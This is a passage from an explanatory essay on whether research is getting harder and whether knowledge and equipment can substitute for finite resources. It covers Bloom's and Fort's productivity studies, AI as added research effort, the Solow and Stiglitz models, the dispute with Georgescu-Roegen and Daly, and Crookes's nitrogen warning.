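| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
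| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | up more than 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on how one measures it. For chips, it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold as one varies the share of each company's research budget assigned to chips. The corn figures differ by a factor of four depending on whether one includes research on pests and weeds. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, extra effort adds less than it seems to, and national research productivity takes 17 years to halve instead of 13. In nearly every case, productivity still falls after these adjustments, but at a different rate. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by other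 economists found a similar pattern outside the United States.

Cotton is an exception, and cancer is a partial one. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. After that, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. In some fields, ideas get easier to find before they get harder, which we wouldn't expect if researchers always pursued the easiest ideas first.

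A more basic difficulty is that the identity measures growth in percentages. Suppose ten plant breeders raise a field's yield from 100 bushels to 102 in a year. Decades later, when the field yields 200 bushels, ten breeders again add two. The same effort has produced the same extra grain, but growth has dropped from 2% to 1%, so measured research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Two more bushels a year may be plenty for a country whose population has levelled off, but eventually won't be enough for one whose demand grows by 2% a year.

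### If research effort stops growing

Research productivity in the American economy as a whole has halved about every 13 years. To keep growth steady, research effort has to double every 13 years, which means increasing by a little over 5% a year.

No country can keep doubling its number of researchers every 13 years with people alone. If 1% of workers do research now and the workforce stays the same size, the share would reach 8% after 39 years and 100% after about 86, leaving nobody to grow food or build what the researchers had designed.

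What happens when effort levels off depends on why productivity has been falling. If it goes on halving every 13 years whatever researchers do, growth halves on the same schedule. Starting from growth of 1.5% a year, all the improvement still to come would add up to about a third. But time by itself is an unlikely cause. Bloom and colleagues favour a type of model in which ideas get harder to find because earlier ones have already been found:

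growth rate = α × S ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly the difficulty rises as technology improves. For the American economy they estimate β at 3.4, so a 1% improvement in technology cuts research productivity by about 3.4%. If S stays fixed, growth slows, but the difficulty then rises more slowly too, so growth shrinks without ever reaching zero.

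| Years from now | Effort needed to keep growth at 1.5% | Growth with fixed effort if productivity halves every 13 years | Growth with fixed effort if difficulty rises only with technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 13 | 2 | 0.75% | 0.90% |
| 26 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.64% |
| 39 | 8 | 0.19% | 0.50% |
| 52 | 16 | 0.09% | 0.41% |

In the last column, technology is about 70% better after a century. If growth had stayed at 1.5%, it would be more than four times as good as at the start. These figures are rough because they rest on one country's record over 85 years, but they illustrate how much slowing progress differs from a ceiling on progress.

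In the same model, the long-run growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If effort grows by 1% a year, technology improves by about 0.3% a year. Once a country cannot put a larger share of its people into research, its research effort can grow only as fast as its population, unless machines can also do research. Slower population growth would then mean slower technical progress, as well as fewer people to feed.

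### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that holds growth back will look like a shortage of ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of seed companies that keep breeding better varieties while farmers don't buy them, because they haven't heard of them or because a new seed is risky. Yields would stall, and research productivity as measured by the identity would fall, even though the breeders were doing as well as ever.

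To avoid this, Fort and colleagues examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched patents to confidential Census Bureau records from 1977 to 2021, which cover almost all private American firms with employees. The overall puzzle also appears in their data, where research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of research, after inflation, had risen about 50% by the 2010s. The ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, which earlier studies had often relied on. Listed companies hold a shrinking share of American patents, so a study confined to them would miss much of the invention elsewhere. Fort and colleagues also found that when a given firm increased its research budget by 10%, the increase was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the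 late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its research could expect only about 40% more patents.

One of Fort and colleagues' results does support the pessimists. When they account for each firm's research spending, the average number of patents per firm declines over the period. They give this little weight because only two of the 18 versions of the test showed a clear decline, and the versions using higher-quality patents did not. But it deserves some weight because research spending is their most direct measure of effort.

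If anything, the link between patents and growth became stronger. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and about 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. But Fort and colleagues found that the growth not explained by patents or by firms' size and age rose until the early 1990s, then fell steadily to roughly its late-1970s level.

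Fort and colleagues therefore think the problem is outside the firm's own research. They suspect that ideas spread less easily than they used to, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping ideas from rivals, but they have not tested this. Some of the missing growth may also be abroad, because their data cover only sales by American establishments, and many American firms now design goods at home and have them made in other countries.

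The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they define ideas differently. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement in output, while Fort and colleagues count patents. American laboratories could be producing plenty of patents while the economy improves less per research dollar, if inventions have become less valuable on average or spread less widely. Fort and colleagues argue that inventions have not become less valuable, because patents are still associated with faster growth in the firms that own them. But this correlation may arise because firms with good prospects both patent more and sell more. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of their paper found that the stock market's valuation of the average patent had fallen.

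How a society should respond to a shortage depends on which explanation is right. If good ideas are running out, the obvious response is more research, though it will be increasingly expensive. If the ideas exist but don't spread, a government could do more by helping farmers and small firms adopt them or by making it harder for dominant companies to block competitors. That would cost less, but the people who benefit from an obstacle are often powerful enough to keep it in place, as Rome's landowners were.

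### What patents miss

A patent shows that an examiner judged an invention new and that somebody thought it worth paying to protect, but not how useful the invention was. Firms keep some of their best methods secret, and a patent office that relaxes its standards will issue more patents even if nobody has become more inventive.

Fort and colleagues measure patent quality by counting how often other firms' patents cite each patent, and by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Citations per research dollar rose for most of the period and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell sharply, but ended higher than they began.

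The surge came mostly from a few industries. Manufacturing firms accounted for 73% of breakthroughs in the 1970s but only 12% in the 2010s, when firms in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, accounted for 37%. Some firms outside manufacturing design physical products, so the shift is less extreme than it looks. Still, the national total can rise even if there are fewer breakthroughs in mining or farming, where many resource limits lie.

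Patents also leave out most of the solutions Tainter had in mind when he wrote about problem-solving. People don't patent fishing quotas, treaties that divide rivers, or policies like Byzantium's decision to compensate soldiers with land, so patent counts can't show whether these are getting harder to agree on.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

A related dispute is about the kind of work researchers do. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) studied 25 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. It classes a work as disruptive if later authors who cite it stop citing its predecessors, as though it had replaced them, and as consolidating existing knowledge if they cite both.

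Their index runs from −1, for work that only consolidates, to 1, for work that only disrupts. Suppose ten later papers cite a discovery, and seven of those don't cite its predecessors while three do. If we ignore papers that cite only the predecessors, the score is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used known theorems to calculate how electrons arrange themselves, scores −0.22.

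Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by between 92% and 100%, depending on the field. For patents, it fell by between 79% and 92% from 1980 to 2010. The decline also appears in leading journals and among Nobel-winning discoveries, so an increase in low-quality papers doesn't explain it. Park and colleagues also doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains it, because different fields would be unlikely to run short at the same time. They attribute the decline partly to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, with a larger share of it their own.

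Critics have objected that the index is sensitive to gaps in the databases. If a database is missing a paper's references, it cannot show whether later papers also cite that paper's predecessors, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Old papers are more likely to have missing references, which would make them look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues had tried to rule out changes in citation habits by repeating the analysis on four other collections of papers, adjusting for the number of references and comparing the results with randomly shuffled citation networks. These checks make the decline more credible, but other databases can have similar gaps, and the size of the decline remains uncertain.

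Even if the average disruptiveness of papers and patents has fallen as much as reported, the number of highly disruptive ones has stayed nearly constant. The average fell largely because researchers now produce far more papers and patents that are less disruptive. Because the total research effort has also grown much larger, a constant number of major discoveries fits the claim that each one takes more effort, but it doesn't suggest that discoveries are about to end.

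Solving a shortage does not necessarily require disruptive work. Kohn and Sham's method, which consolidated earlier theory, won a Nobel Prize and is now a standard tool in the search for new battery materials and catalysts. Many small improvements to a desalination membrane could save a town from running out of water without replacing existing theory.

### Slower progress and a particular shortage

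The chip industry shows how much progress is possible while research productivity falls. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate grew 18-fold, yet the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, which measures how much research productivity falls for a given improvement in technology, is 0.2 for chips, the lowest of any field they studied. Research productivity still fell quickly because demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept increasing their research spending. A steep fall can therefore result from rapid progress, and we can't tell from the fall alone how close a field is to exhaustion.

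New fields can also replace old ones. Fort and colleagues interpret the burst of breakthroughs around the personal computer and the internet as part of a cycle in which basic research opens an area, applied research works through it, and the yield drops until another area opens. Breakthroughs had begun to rise again by the end of their data. The idea that research gets harder because the easiest discoveries are made first leaves out the new fields that research sometimes opens. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, in Works in Progress, warns that this idea is so intuitive that it may steer people away from other explanations.

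This evidence supports the milder part of Tainter's argument. Extra research seems to bring less improvement than it once did, at least in percentage terms. But the total benefit is still rising, and the United States spends only a few per cent of its income on research, so it could spend more. These figures do not resemble the far end of Tainter's curve, where extra effort leaves a society worse off.

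They are also poor evidence about any particular shortage, because a national growth rate is an average over everything people buy. An economy can grow by 2% a year because phones and software improve while its farmers make no progress against a falling water table. Conversely, a team in a stagnant economy might find a cheap way to recover phosphorus from sewage. Even among four American crops that rely on much the same science, research on cotton became more productive by one measure while research on corn became far less so.

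Technology also has to improve before the resource runs out. The town from the first section has twenty years of water in its aquifer. If it can't afford desalination until the cost has halved, and the cost falls by 3% a year, it will have to wait about 23 years. It would then be without water for about three years, despite steady progress. Whether people can direct research towards the scarce resource in time therefore matters more to the town than whether research in general is slowing down. High prices help to direct research this way, as they did for chips, but only where somebody has to pay for using up the resource.

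### AI as a source of research effort

The researchers in Bloom and colleagues' identity need not be human. AI systems now do some research, and a company can add more of them without waiting for people to grow up and complete their doctorates. They may also reduce the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described, because developers can copy a trained system, while each person has to learn a field from the beginning.

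Whether AI offsets the rising difficulty of research depends on whether research effort keeps growing. In the model with β at 3.4, suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten and then adds nothing more. Technology's growth rate jumps from 1.5% to 15% a year, but falls back to 1.5% after about 18 years because ideas get harder to find. By then technology is roughly twice as good, and growth keeps slowing. If AI instead made research effort grow by 20% every year, technology would keep improving by about 6% a year. Both calculations assume that AI helps equally with every kind of research, and that people put its ideas to use as readily as earlier ones.

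*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research institute where one of Fort's co-authors works, questions the second assumption. It considers a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses". If Bloom and colleagues are right that each researcher achieves less, that many extra researchers are what the economy needs. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacles are elsewhere and may hold up any extra ideas. EIG suggests these obstacles could include the slow spread of methods from leading firms to the rest, an ageing population that starts fewer companies, and established firms that use political connections to protect themselves. It still expects AI to raise growth in other ways, for instance by making services cheaper.

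The 2026 evidence from Fort and colleagues helps to identify possible bottlenecks, but their patent data stop in 2016 and the figures from Bloom and colleagues stop in 2015, so neither can measure the effect of AI on research. Fort and colleagues say AI could raise productivity across many firms at once, but they expect its effects to be hard to trace because some firms will adopt it much sooner than others. Past trends in research productivity are a weak guide to a period in which the supply of researchers may change this much, though they are a better guide to how long people take to adopt what researchers produce.

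For physical resources, testing and building may well become the main constraint. Plant breeders have to grow a new variety of wheat through several seasons to see how it copes with drought, and engineers have to run a new membrane in real seawater to find out how soon it clogs. Suppose a technique needs five years of research followed by ten years of trials, permits and construction. If AI makes the research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the wait falls from fifteen years to ten and a half. AI could also shorten some of the later steps by simulating tests or drafting applications, but physical construction would still take time. The desalination plant in Corpus Christi needed no new invention, yet it was still about four years from opening when the council turned it down.

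## When knowledge and equipment can replace a finite resource

A society that takes a fixed amount from a finite stock every year will eventually use it up, however good its engineers are. In 1974 several economists found that people could still maintain their standard of living forever if knowledge and equipment could replace the resource easily enough. Most of the later dispute has been about that condition.

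### What a rising price does

Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to extract, which leaves the owner $50. If the interest rate is 5%, an owner who sells now and banks the money will have $52.50 next year. Leaving the oil in the ground makes sense only if the owner expects to earn at least that much from it next year. If most owners expect less, they pump more now and today's price drops, and if they expect more, they hold oil back and it rises. In a competitive market, the owner's margin over the cost of extraction should therefore grow at the rate of interest, as the economist Joseph Stiglitz explains in a chapter of Smith's collection *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979). If extraction still costs $30 in 14 years, the barrel would sell for about $129.

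Expected scarcity thus raises the price long before the oil runs out, which gives people time to respond. Drivers buy smaller cars, oil companies work deposits that would have lost money at $80, and chemists look for other fuels. If a backstop technology exists by then, such as a synthetic fuel that costs $110, oil cannot sell for much more than that.

This works only if owners trust that the oil will still be theirs in fourteen years, and if inventors have credit, courts and customers. An owner who fears a coup will pump as fast as possible, whatever the interest rate. Barbier and Homer-Dixon, in *Resource Scarcity and Innovation*, argue that in poor countries a worsening shortage can cause social conflict that disrupts the institutions and policies on which innovation and market responses depend. This is close to Tainter's worry about problem-solving capacity, except that here the shortage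 itself reduces that capacity.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist who became the best-known critic of these theories, raised a different objection. In his comments in Smith's collection, he says that an auction finds the true value of the Mona Lisa only if everyone who might want it can bid, and people who have not been born cannot bid for oil. Stiglitz answered that today's owner can sell to a later owner, who can sell to one later still, so the demand of distant generations affects today's price. Georgescu-Roegen replied that people rarely plan more than about thirty years ahead. Even if they did, they would give the distant future very little weight, because at 5% interest, $1 received in 200 years is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today.

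### Measuring substitution

How much a higher price achieves depends on how easily people can do without the resource. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ:

σ = % change in equipment used per unit of resource ÷ % change in the resource's price relative to equipment

If copper becomes 10% more expensive relative to machinery, and manufacturers respond by using 5% more machinery per tonne of copper, σ is 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is 2. If they use 10% more, σ is 1, and copper's share of total spending stays the same however scarce copper gets.

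In the simplest formula, σ never changes. With K for equipment (economists say "capital") and R for the amount of resource used each year, output Q is

Q = [aK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)R<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight given to equipment. The formula breaks down when σ is 1, and economists then use its limiting case, Q = K<sup>a</sup>R<sup>1−a</sup>, known as the Cobb-Douglas function. Suppose that a is one half, and that 100 units of equipment and 100 of the resource produce 100 units of output. The table gives the equipment needed to keep output at 100 as the resource dwindles.

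| Resource used per year | Equipment needed, σ = 2 | Equipment needed, σ = 1 | Equipment needed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 150 | 167 | 300 |
| 50 | 167 | 200 | impossible |
| 10 | 284 | 1,000 | impossible |
| 1 | 361 | 10,000 | impossible |
| 0 | 400 | impossible | impossible |

When σ is 2, people can eventually manage without the resource. When σ is 0.5, a unit of resource can never yield more than two units of output, so no amount of equipment can make up for losing more than half of the supply. In the Cobb-Douglas case, which lies between these two, some of the resource is always necessary, but even a small amount is enough if there is enough equipment.

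A small cut in resource use takes about the same amount of equipment in all three cases. Using 90 units of the resource instead of 100 takes about 111 units of equipment when σ is 2 or 1, and about 113 when it is 0.5. A country that has saved a little copper without much trouble therefore can't tell from this which case applies to it.

### The models of 1974

Robert Solow said he had been "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth*, like everyone else, and had then decided to find out what economic theory had to say about exhaustible resources. Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, reconstructs the models that he and Stiglitz published in 1974, and the quarrel that followed. They started from this production function:

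Q = K<sup>α</sup>R<sup>β</sup>L<sup>γ</sup>, with α + β + γ = 1

L is labour. A 1% increase in equipment raises output by about α%, and β and γ are the corresponding percentages for the resource and labour. In a competitive market, these exponents are also the shares of national income that go to owners of equipment, owners of the resource and workers.

Solow chose the Cobb-Douglas form, in which σ equals 1, because he wanted a case where the answer wasn't obvious in advance. When σ is above 1, production can do without the resource, so its exhaustion doesn't matter much. When σ is below 1, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output, so a finite stock yields a finite total and no level of consumption above zero can last forever.

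He then asked whether a constant population could consume a constant amount forever without technical progress. It can if and only if α is greater than β, meaning that equipment matters more to output than the resource does.

To see why, suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, and the country starts with equipment worth three years of output. Each year it invests everything it earns from the resource, which is 10% of output, and consumes the rest. John Hartwick later proposed this investment rule for countries living off a finite resource in general. The country's equipment doubles in 30 years and quadruples in 90. Because α is three times β, doubling the equipment lets the country cut its resource use to an eighth without losing output, and quadrupling it allows a cut to a sixty-fourth. All the resource the country will ever use adds up to only 15 years' worth at the initial rate. If α and β were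 equal, doubling the equipment would only halve resource use. Use would then fall so slowly that the total would eventually exceed any finite stock.

However, equipment in Solow's model never wears out. If 5% of it needed replacing every year, replacements would take 15% of output at the start, 60% once the stock had quadrupled, and more than the country's entire output once the stock had grown sevenfold. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) point out that a constant rate of decay badly damages Solow's result. With such decay and no technical progress, the country could maintain its standard of living for a long time, but not forever.

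Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, in the same journal issue, asked which path a planner should choose. Their planner maximises the sum of everyone's welfare over time, but gives welfare less weight the later it comes. Dietz and Neumayer, in *Economics and Governance for Sustainable Development*, report that consumption in models of this type falls to zero in the long run unless one is very optimistic about how little the resource constrains the economy. The planner may choose this decline even when a constant standard of living is possible, because a gain today outweighs a much larger loss to people far in the future.

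Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, added technical progress and a growing population. Technology multiplies output by a factor that grows at a constant rate λ:

Q = e<sup>λt</sup>K<sup>α</sup>R<sup>β</sup>L<sup>γ</sup>

If population grows at rate n, consumption per person can stay constant for ever if and only if

n < λ/β

The formula follows from adding up growth rates. Along a steady path, output and equipment both grow as fast as the population, so output per person is constant. Resource use has to shrink, but it can shrink as slowly as one likes if the stock is large enough relative to initial use. Technical progress then has to offset the gap between population growth and growth in resource use, which reduces output growth by slightly more than β × n each year.

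If technology improves by 1% a year and the resource accounts for 5% of national income, population could grow by up to 20% a year. If technology improves by only 0.2% a year and the resource accounts for half of national income, the limit is 0.4% a year, about half the rate at which the world's population is growing. If population is constant, any positive rate of progress is enough.

The 20% figure is suspect. With β at 0.05, a 1% improvement in technology makes up for an 18% cut in resource use. If technology improved by 1% a year, an economy could use 18% less oil every year and, after ten years, still produce the same quantity of goods with about 14% of the oil. No industrial country could do that with its current techniques and rate of progress. Oil earns a small share of income today partly because it is plentiful, and the Cobb-Douglas function keeps that share fixed however little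 oil is left. If σ were below 1, the share would rise as oil grew scarce, and the condition would become increasingly hard to meet.

The constant λ is also an assumption. Groth and Schou (2002) point out that growth in Stiglitz's model relies on technical progress from outside the model, which requires no research. The evidence that research productivity is falling is less damaging here than one might expect, though. Suppose research effort stays fixed and progress slows as Bloom and colleagues' model implies, so that technology is only 70% better after a century. With a constant population and no extra equipment, output could still stay constant for ever as long as β was below about 0.29. The assumption about substitution matters more than the speed of invention, because with σ at 1 it is enough that progress in that model never reaches a ceiling, even though it slows.

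### A stock that lasts for ever

What these models require is easier to judge without the production function. Suppose a mineral stock would last 100 years at the present rate of use. If people use 1% less each year than the year before, it never runs out. After the first year, 99 years' worth is left at the original rate, but use has also fallen by 1%, so the remainder would last 100 years at the new rate. The same happens every year after that.

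To get the same services from a shrinking supply of the mineral, people must use it about 1% more efficiently each year. They need to get 1.8 times as much out of each tonne after 60 years, ten times as much after 230 years, and about 1,100 times as much after 700 years, and the requirement keeps growing. If the population also grows by 1% a year, efficiency must improve by about 2% a year.

In some services, such as computing, knowledge and equipment might still replace much of the energy used. Each elementary step in a computer's calculation takes thousands of times more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information. Other services are much closer to a physical minimum. Good desalination plants use about three kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water, and no process can separate salt from seawater with much less than one. The best LED lamps could perhaps double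 their light per watt, but could not increase it tenfold. An adult needs more than 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and crops can't grow without phosphorus. Progress in one service may not help with another, since more efficient computing does little for a farmer who has run out of fertiliser.

The effect of a minimum energy requirement depends on whether the energy comes from a finite stock or a renewable flow. If desalination needs at least one kilowatt-hour per cubic metre and all electricity comes from a finite store of gas, desalination will eventually stop. If the electricity comes from sunlight, the minimum limits only how much water people can make each year, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times more energy than people use.

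Materials are different again, because using them doesn't destroy the atoms. If people recover 90% of a metal each time they recycle it, every tonne mined provides ten tonnes' worth of use in total, and at 99% it provides a hundred. But as long as some metal is lost each time, the total is finite, and the stock can last forever only if people keep finding ways to do more with each tonne.

### Georgescu-Roegen, Daly and the laws of physics

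Georgescu-Roegen thought Solow and Stiglitz had performed a "conjuring trick". A production function on paper can have any form its author likes, he argued, but real production turns materials into other materials and uses up energy that nobody can use again. Energy never disappears, but it spreads out into forms too diffuse to do work, so a lump of coal burns only once. The physicist Sadi Carnot had also proved in 1824 that any engine running on heat has a maximum efficiency:

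maximum efficiency = (T<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>0</sub>)/T<sub>1</sub>

T<sub>1</sub> is the temperature of the heat source and T<sub>0</sub> that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 550 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, the maximum efficiency is 64%. The best coal-fired power stations already reach more than 45%, so engineers cannot raise their efficiency by as much as half at a given steam temperature.

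Georgescu-Roegen inferred from cases like this that all technology has such a limit. Couix finds this inference hasty. Carnot's formula applies to engines that turn heat into work, but Georgescu-Roegen first used it in a passage about extracting fuel from the ground, which is a different process. He also never explained how a limit on energy limits the value people get from what they make.

His argument about equipment was stronger. He pointed out that machines are made of materials, so accumulating them uses up resources. Couix replies that Solow and Stiglitz had allowed for this, because in their models investment comes out of an output that takes resources to produce. This is mathematically correct, but in Solow's model the stock of equipment grows without limit while total resource use over all time stays finite, so the resources needed for each additional machine must shrink towards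 zero. Ayres and Miller (1980), in *The Role of Technological Change*, built a model in which knowledge can replace scarce resources, but every unit of equipment contains some minimum amount of material and wears out. They found that efficiency then has an upper limit.

Georgescu-Roegen died in 1994. Three years later, the journal *Ecological Economics* devoted an issue to him, and his former student Herman Daly repeated the charge in a paper there. Costanza (1997) wrote in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* that Daly's paper was almost a direct challenge to Solow and Stiglitz, and that it seemed a good opportunity for them to respond at last.

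Daly compared production to baking. He saw equipment and resources as mostly complements, meaning that people need both, as a cook needs both an oven and flour. Solow and Stiglitz's formula requires some flour, but it implies that the cook could make the cake a thousand times bigger with the same amount, just by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens. This is impossible because a cake can't weigh more than its ingredients.

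Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, answered that economists measure output by the value of the services it provides, not by weight. A pocket calculator weighing a few ounces does work that once took many pounds of machinery. More precise machines waste less of a scarce material, and the machines themselves can be made from plentiful materials. He added that a soft-drink can contains far less aluminium than it used to.

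Stiglitz's argument about units is the stronger one. A calculator isn't more useful for being heavier, and even some of Daly's allies conceded the point. Robert Ayres, who had worked on the 1980 model, later denied that there was any finite upper limit to the services a given material could provide, since people can reuse, repair and recycle it. But Stiglitz's example of an aluminium can also shows that a product needs some minimum amount of material. A can weighed about 20 grams in the early 1970s and weighs about 13 now, a fall of roughly 1% a year. After another 700 years at that rate, it would weigh 11 milligrams, less than a grain of rice, which is too little aluminium to hold a third of a litre of fizzy drink.

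Stiglitz wrote that the models are for "the next 50–60 years" and that nobody takes seriously the fact that they run on to infinity. Several contributors to the issue suspected him of inventing this defence to escape criticism, and Couix thinks they had a point, because Solow had earlier written about population as though the models covered the very long run. But Stiglitz had said much the same in 1979, when he set aside the laws of thermodynamics and said he was concerned with the more immediate future. Over 60 years, an economy that has a century's supply needs less than a doubling of efficiency, and hardly anyone disputes that this is possible. But a model that is good for 60 years can't support the more striking claim that a finite stock could sustain people for ever.

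Solow called the law of entropy, which says that usable energy is always running down, "of no immediate practical importance" for modelling a brief moment in a small corner of the universe. Daly answered that not being able to burn the same coal twice is practical enough. Solow's better reply was that the real issue is whether renewable resources can replace non-renewable ones. As Couix notes, Solow's 1974 model contains no renewable resource, so he can't defend the model this way, but it is still a good answer to the worry about energy. By 2009 Solow had come to think that a backstop technology, such as solar power, was a more realistic way to think about the very long run than his 1974 model. It then matters when the backstop becomes available, which nobody knows in advance.

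Daly also distinguished between substitution that uses existing techniques and substitution that requires a new invention. At any given moment, people know a limited number of ways to bake a cake, and even the one that needs the least flour still needs some. If the production function describes existing techniques, output per unit of resource must have a maximum, and Solow's result no longer holds. Stiglitz's result might survive with a different production function, because it depends on techniques improving over time. Neither Solow nor Stiglitz replied to this point in 1997. If Daly is right, equipment alone cannot allow people to live indefinitely on a shrinking stock, and doing so would depend entirely on future inventions.

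### Possible, but how likely?

In 1974, Solow and Stiglitz described economies that need a finite resource but whose living standards don't have to fall, and stated exactly what those economies require. Their models refute the common argument that living standards must eventually fall because a resource is both necessary and finite. Solow and Stiglitz did not show that the real economy meets those requirements, or estimate the chance that it does.

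Whether knowledge and equipment can replace a finite resource depends on how fast technology will improve and on what σ, the elasticity of substitution between the resource and other inputs, will be when very little of the resource is left. Economists have tried to estimate σ from past data. Solow and Stiglitz cited work by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that put it above 1. Stiglitz also argued in 1979 that if σ were well below 1, the owners of scarce resources would have been taking a fast-growing share of national income. He saw no such general trend over the previous century, and landowners' share, once as high as 50%, had fallen a long way.

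These data come from a period when people were using more of most resources nearly every year, so they provide little evidence about what happens as use falls towards zero. Stiglitz accepted that two theories could fit the past equally well and have very different implications for the future. He suspected that the statistical errors were too large to settle the argument between optimists and pessimists. Georgescu-Roegen compared the problem to predicting hardened arteries. Doctors know that old people tend to get them because they have watched millions of people grow old, but someone who had observed only one healthy person, up to the age of thirty, might conclude that it would never happen. Predictions about resources have the same limitation, because nobody has watched another civilisation use up a planet.

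Stiglitz put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that people cannot switch to other materials or to goods that need less of the scarce one, that their tastes won't adapt, and that the prospects for better techniques are poor. Georgescu-Roegen objected that the optimists had not proved that substitution was easy either. Neither side can fairly leave the proof to the other. Couix concludes that neither proved its claim, and Castle, Berrens and Polasky (1996), in *The Economics of Sustainability*, think that only time can settle which view is right. For particular resources, though, some answers are already available. Solar electricity already replaces electricity from coal, for example, but no substitute exists for the phosphorus in plants.

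### Limits that have no price

The resource in the 1974 models is something like oil or copper, which somebody owns and sells. The models leave out the buildup of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so a country could comfortably meet Stiglitz's condition and still wreck its climate by burning coal.

Prices can even encourage the damage. Suppose coal sells for $100 a tonne, and burning a tonne does $200 of harm through the carbon dioxide it releases. A power company pays only $100 of the full $300 cost. If a new machine lets miners sell the coal for $80, the company has a reason to burn more of it, and carbon dioxide builds up faster in the atmosphere. Inventors respond to the costs that their customers pay, so they work on saving fuel and labour, and hardly at all on limiting carbon dioxide. The price of coal may keep falling even as the climate nears serious damage.

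Stiglitz agreed with Daly about this. In 1979 he wrote that air and water need some form of government action, and in 1997 he called it imperative to correct market failures such as pollution. The usual remedy is a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide, or a limited number of permits that companies can trade. In the example, a tax equal to the harm would raise the price of coal to $300, and savings, substitutes and inventions would follow as they do for oil. But the government must first estimate the harm, much of which will come decades later and in other countries.

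Dietz and Neumayer explain that even the right tax would not guarantee that later generations are as well off as this one, because an efficient economy may still run down what it leaves them. They describe a further rule that a government could adopt, which is that the total value of a country's equipment, skills and natural resources must not shrink. The World Bank publishes estimates of the yearly change in this total for more than 150 countries. A country that fells a forest and builds factories of equal value meets the rule. Economists call this weak sustainability, and it is based on the assumption that factories can do whatever the forest did. Daly and other ecological economists prefer strong sustainability, under which a society must also preserve the natural systems that it cannot replace.

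## What past escapes from scarcity show

Economic theory can show that an escape from scarcity is possible, but people who argue that one is likely usually rely on history, in which shortages that experts thought certain often didn't happen. England's switch from wood to coal is a familiar example, but the figures for it are poor. Later escapes involving nitrogen, metals and oil are better documented, and the details are less reassuring than the usual short accounts.

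### Nitrogen after 1898

In his *Address of the President before the British Association* (1898), the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's bread eaters would soon run short of wheat. He counted 516.5 million of them, with more than six million added every year. He calculated that if every country grew wheat on all the land it could spare, the harvest would keep up with demand only until 1931.

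The alternative was to grow more on each acre. At Rothamsted, an English research farm, one field averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with sodium nitrate and other minerals. Wheat needs nitrogen that is "fixed", or chemically combined with other elements, and the only large deposits of it lay in the Chilean desert. Crookes estimated that raising the world's average yield from 12.7 bushels to 20 would take 12 million extra tons of nitrate a year, about ten times what Chile exported. Even on a generous estimate, the deposits would last four years at that rate.

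Crookes thought famine could be avoided. The air above every square yard of ground holds about seven tons of nitrogen, and he called on chemists to find a way to fix it in a form plants could use. The Spectator, a London weekly, compared his warning to the one Jevons had given about coal.

Within a few years, Norwegian engineers were using hydropower to fix nitrogen by imitating lightning, according to *A Nitrogen budget for Norway*. A better process soon replaced theirs. Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in 1909, and Carl Bosch scaled up the reaction in 1913. *Toward the Decarbonization of Ammonia Production* (2026) puts world ammonia output at about 183 million tons a year, most of it for fertiliser, and estimates that half the world's people depend on food grown with it. The 12 million tons of nitrate that Crookes wanted would have contained about 2 million tons of nitrogen.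 Farmers now spread about 115 million tons of synthetic nitrogen a year, according to *Self-fertilizing crops* (2025).

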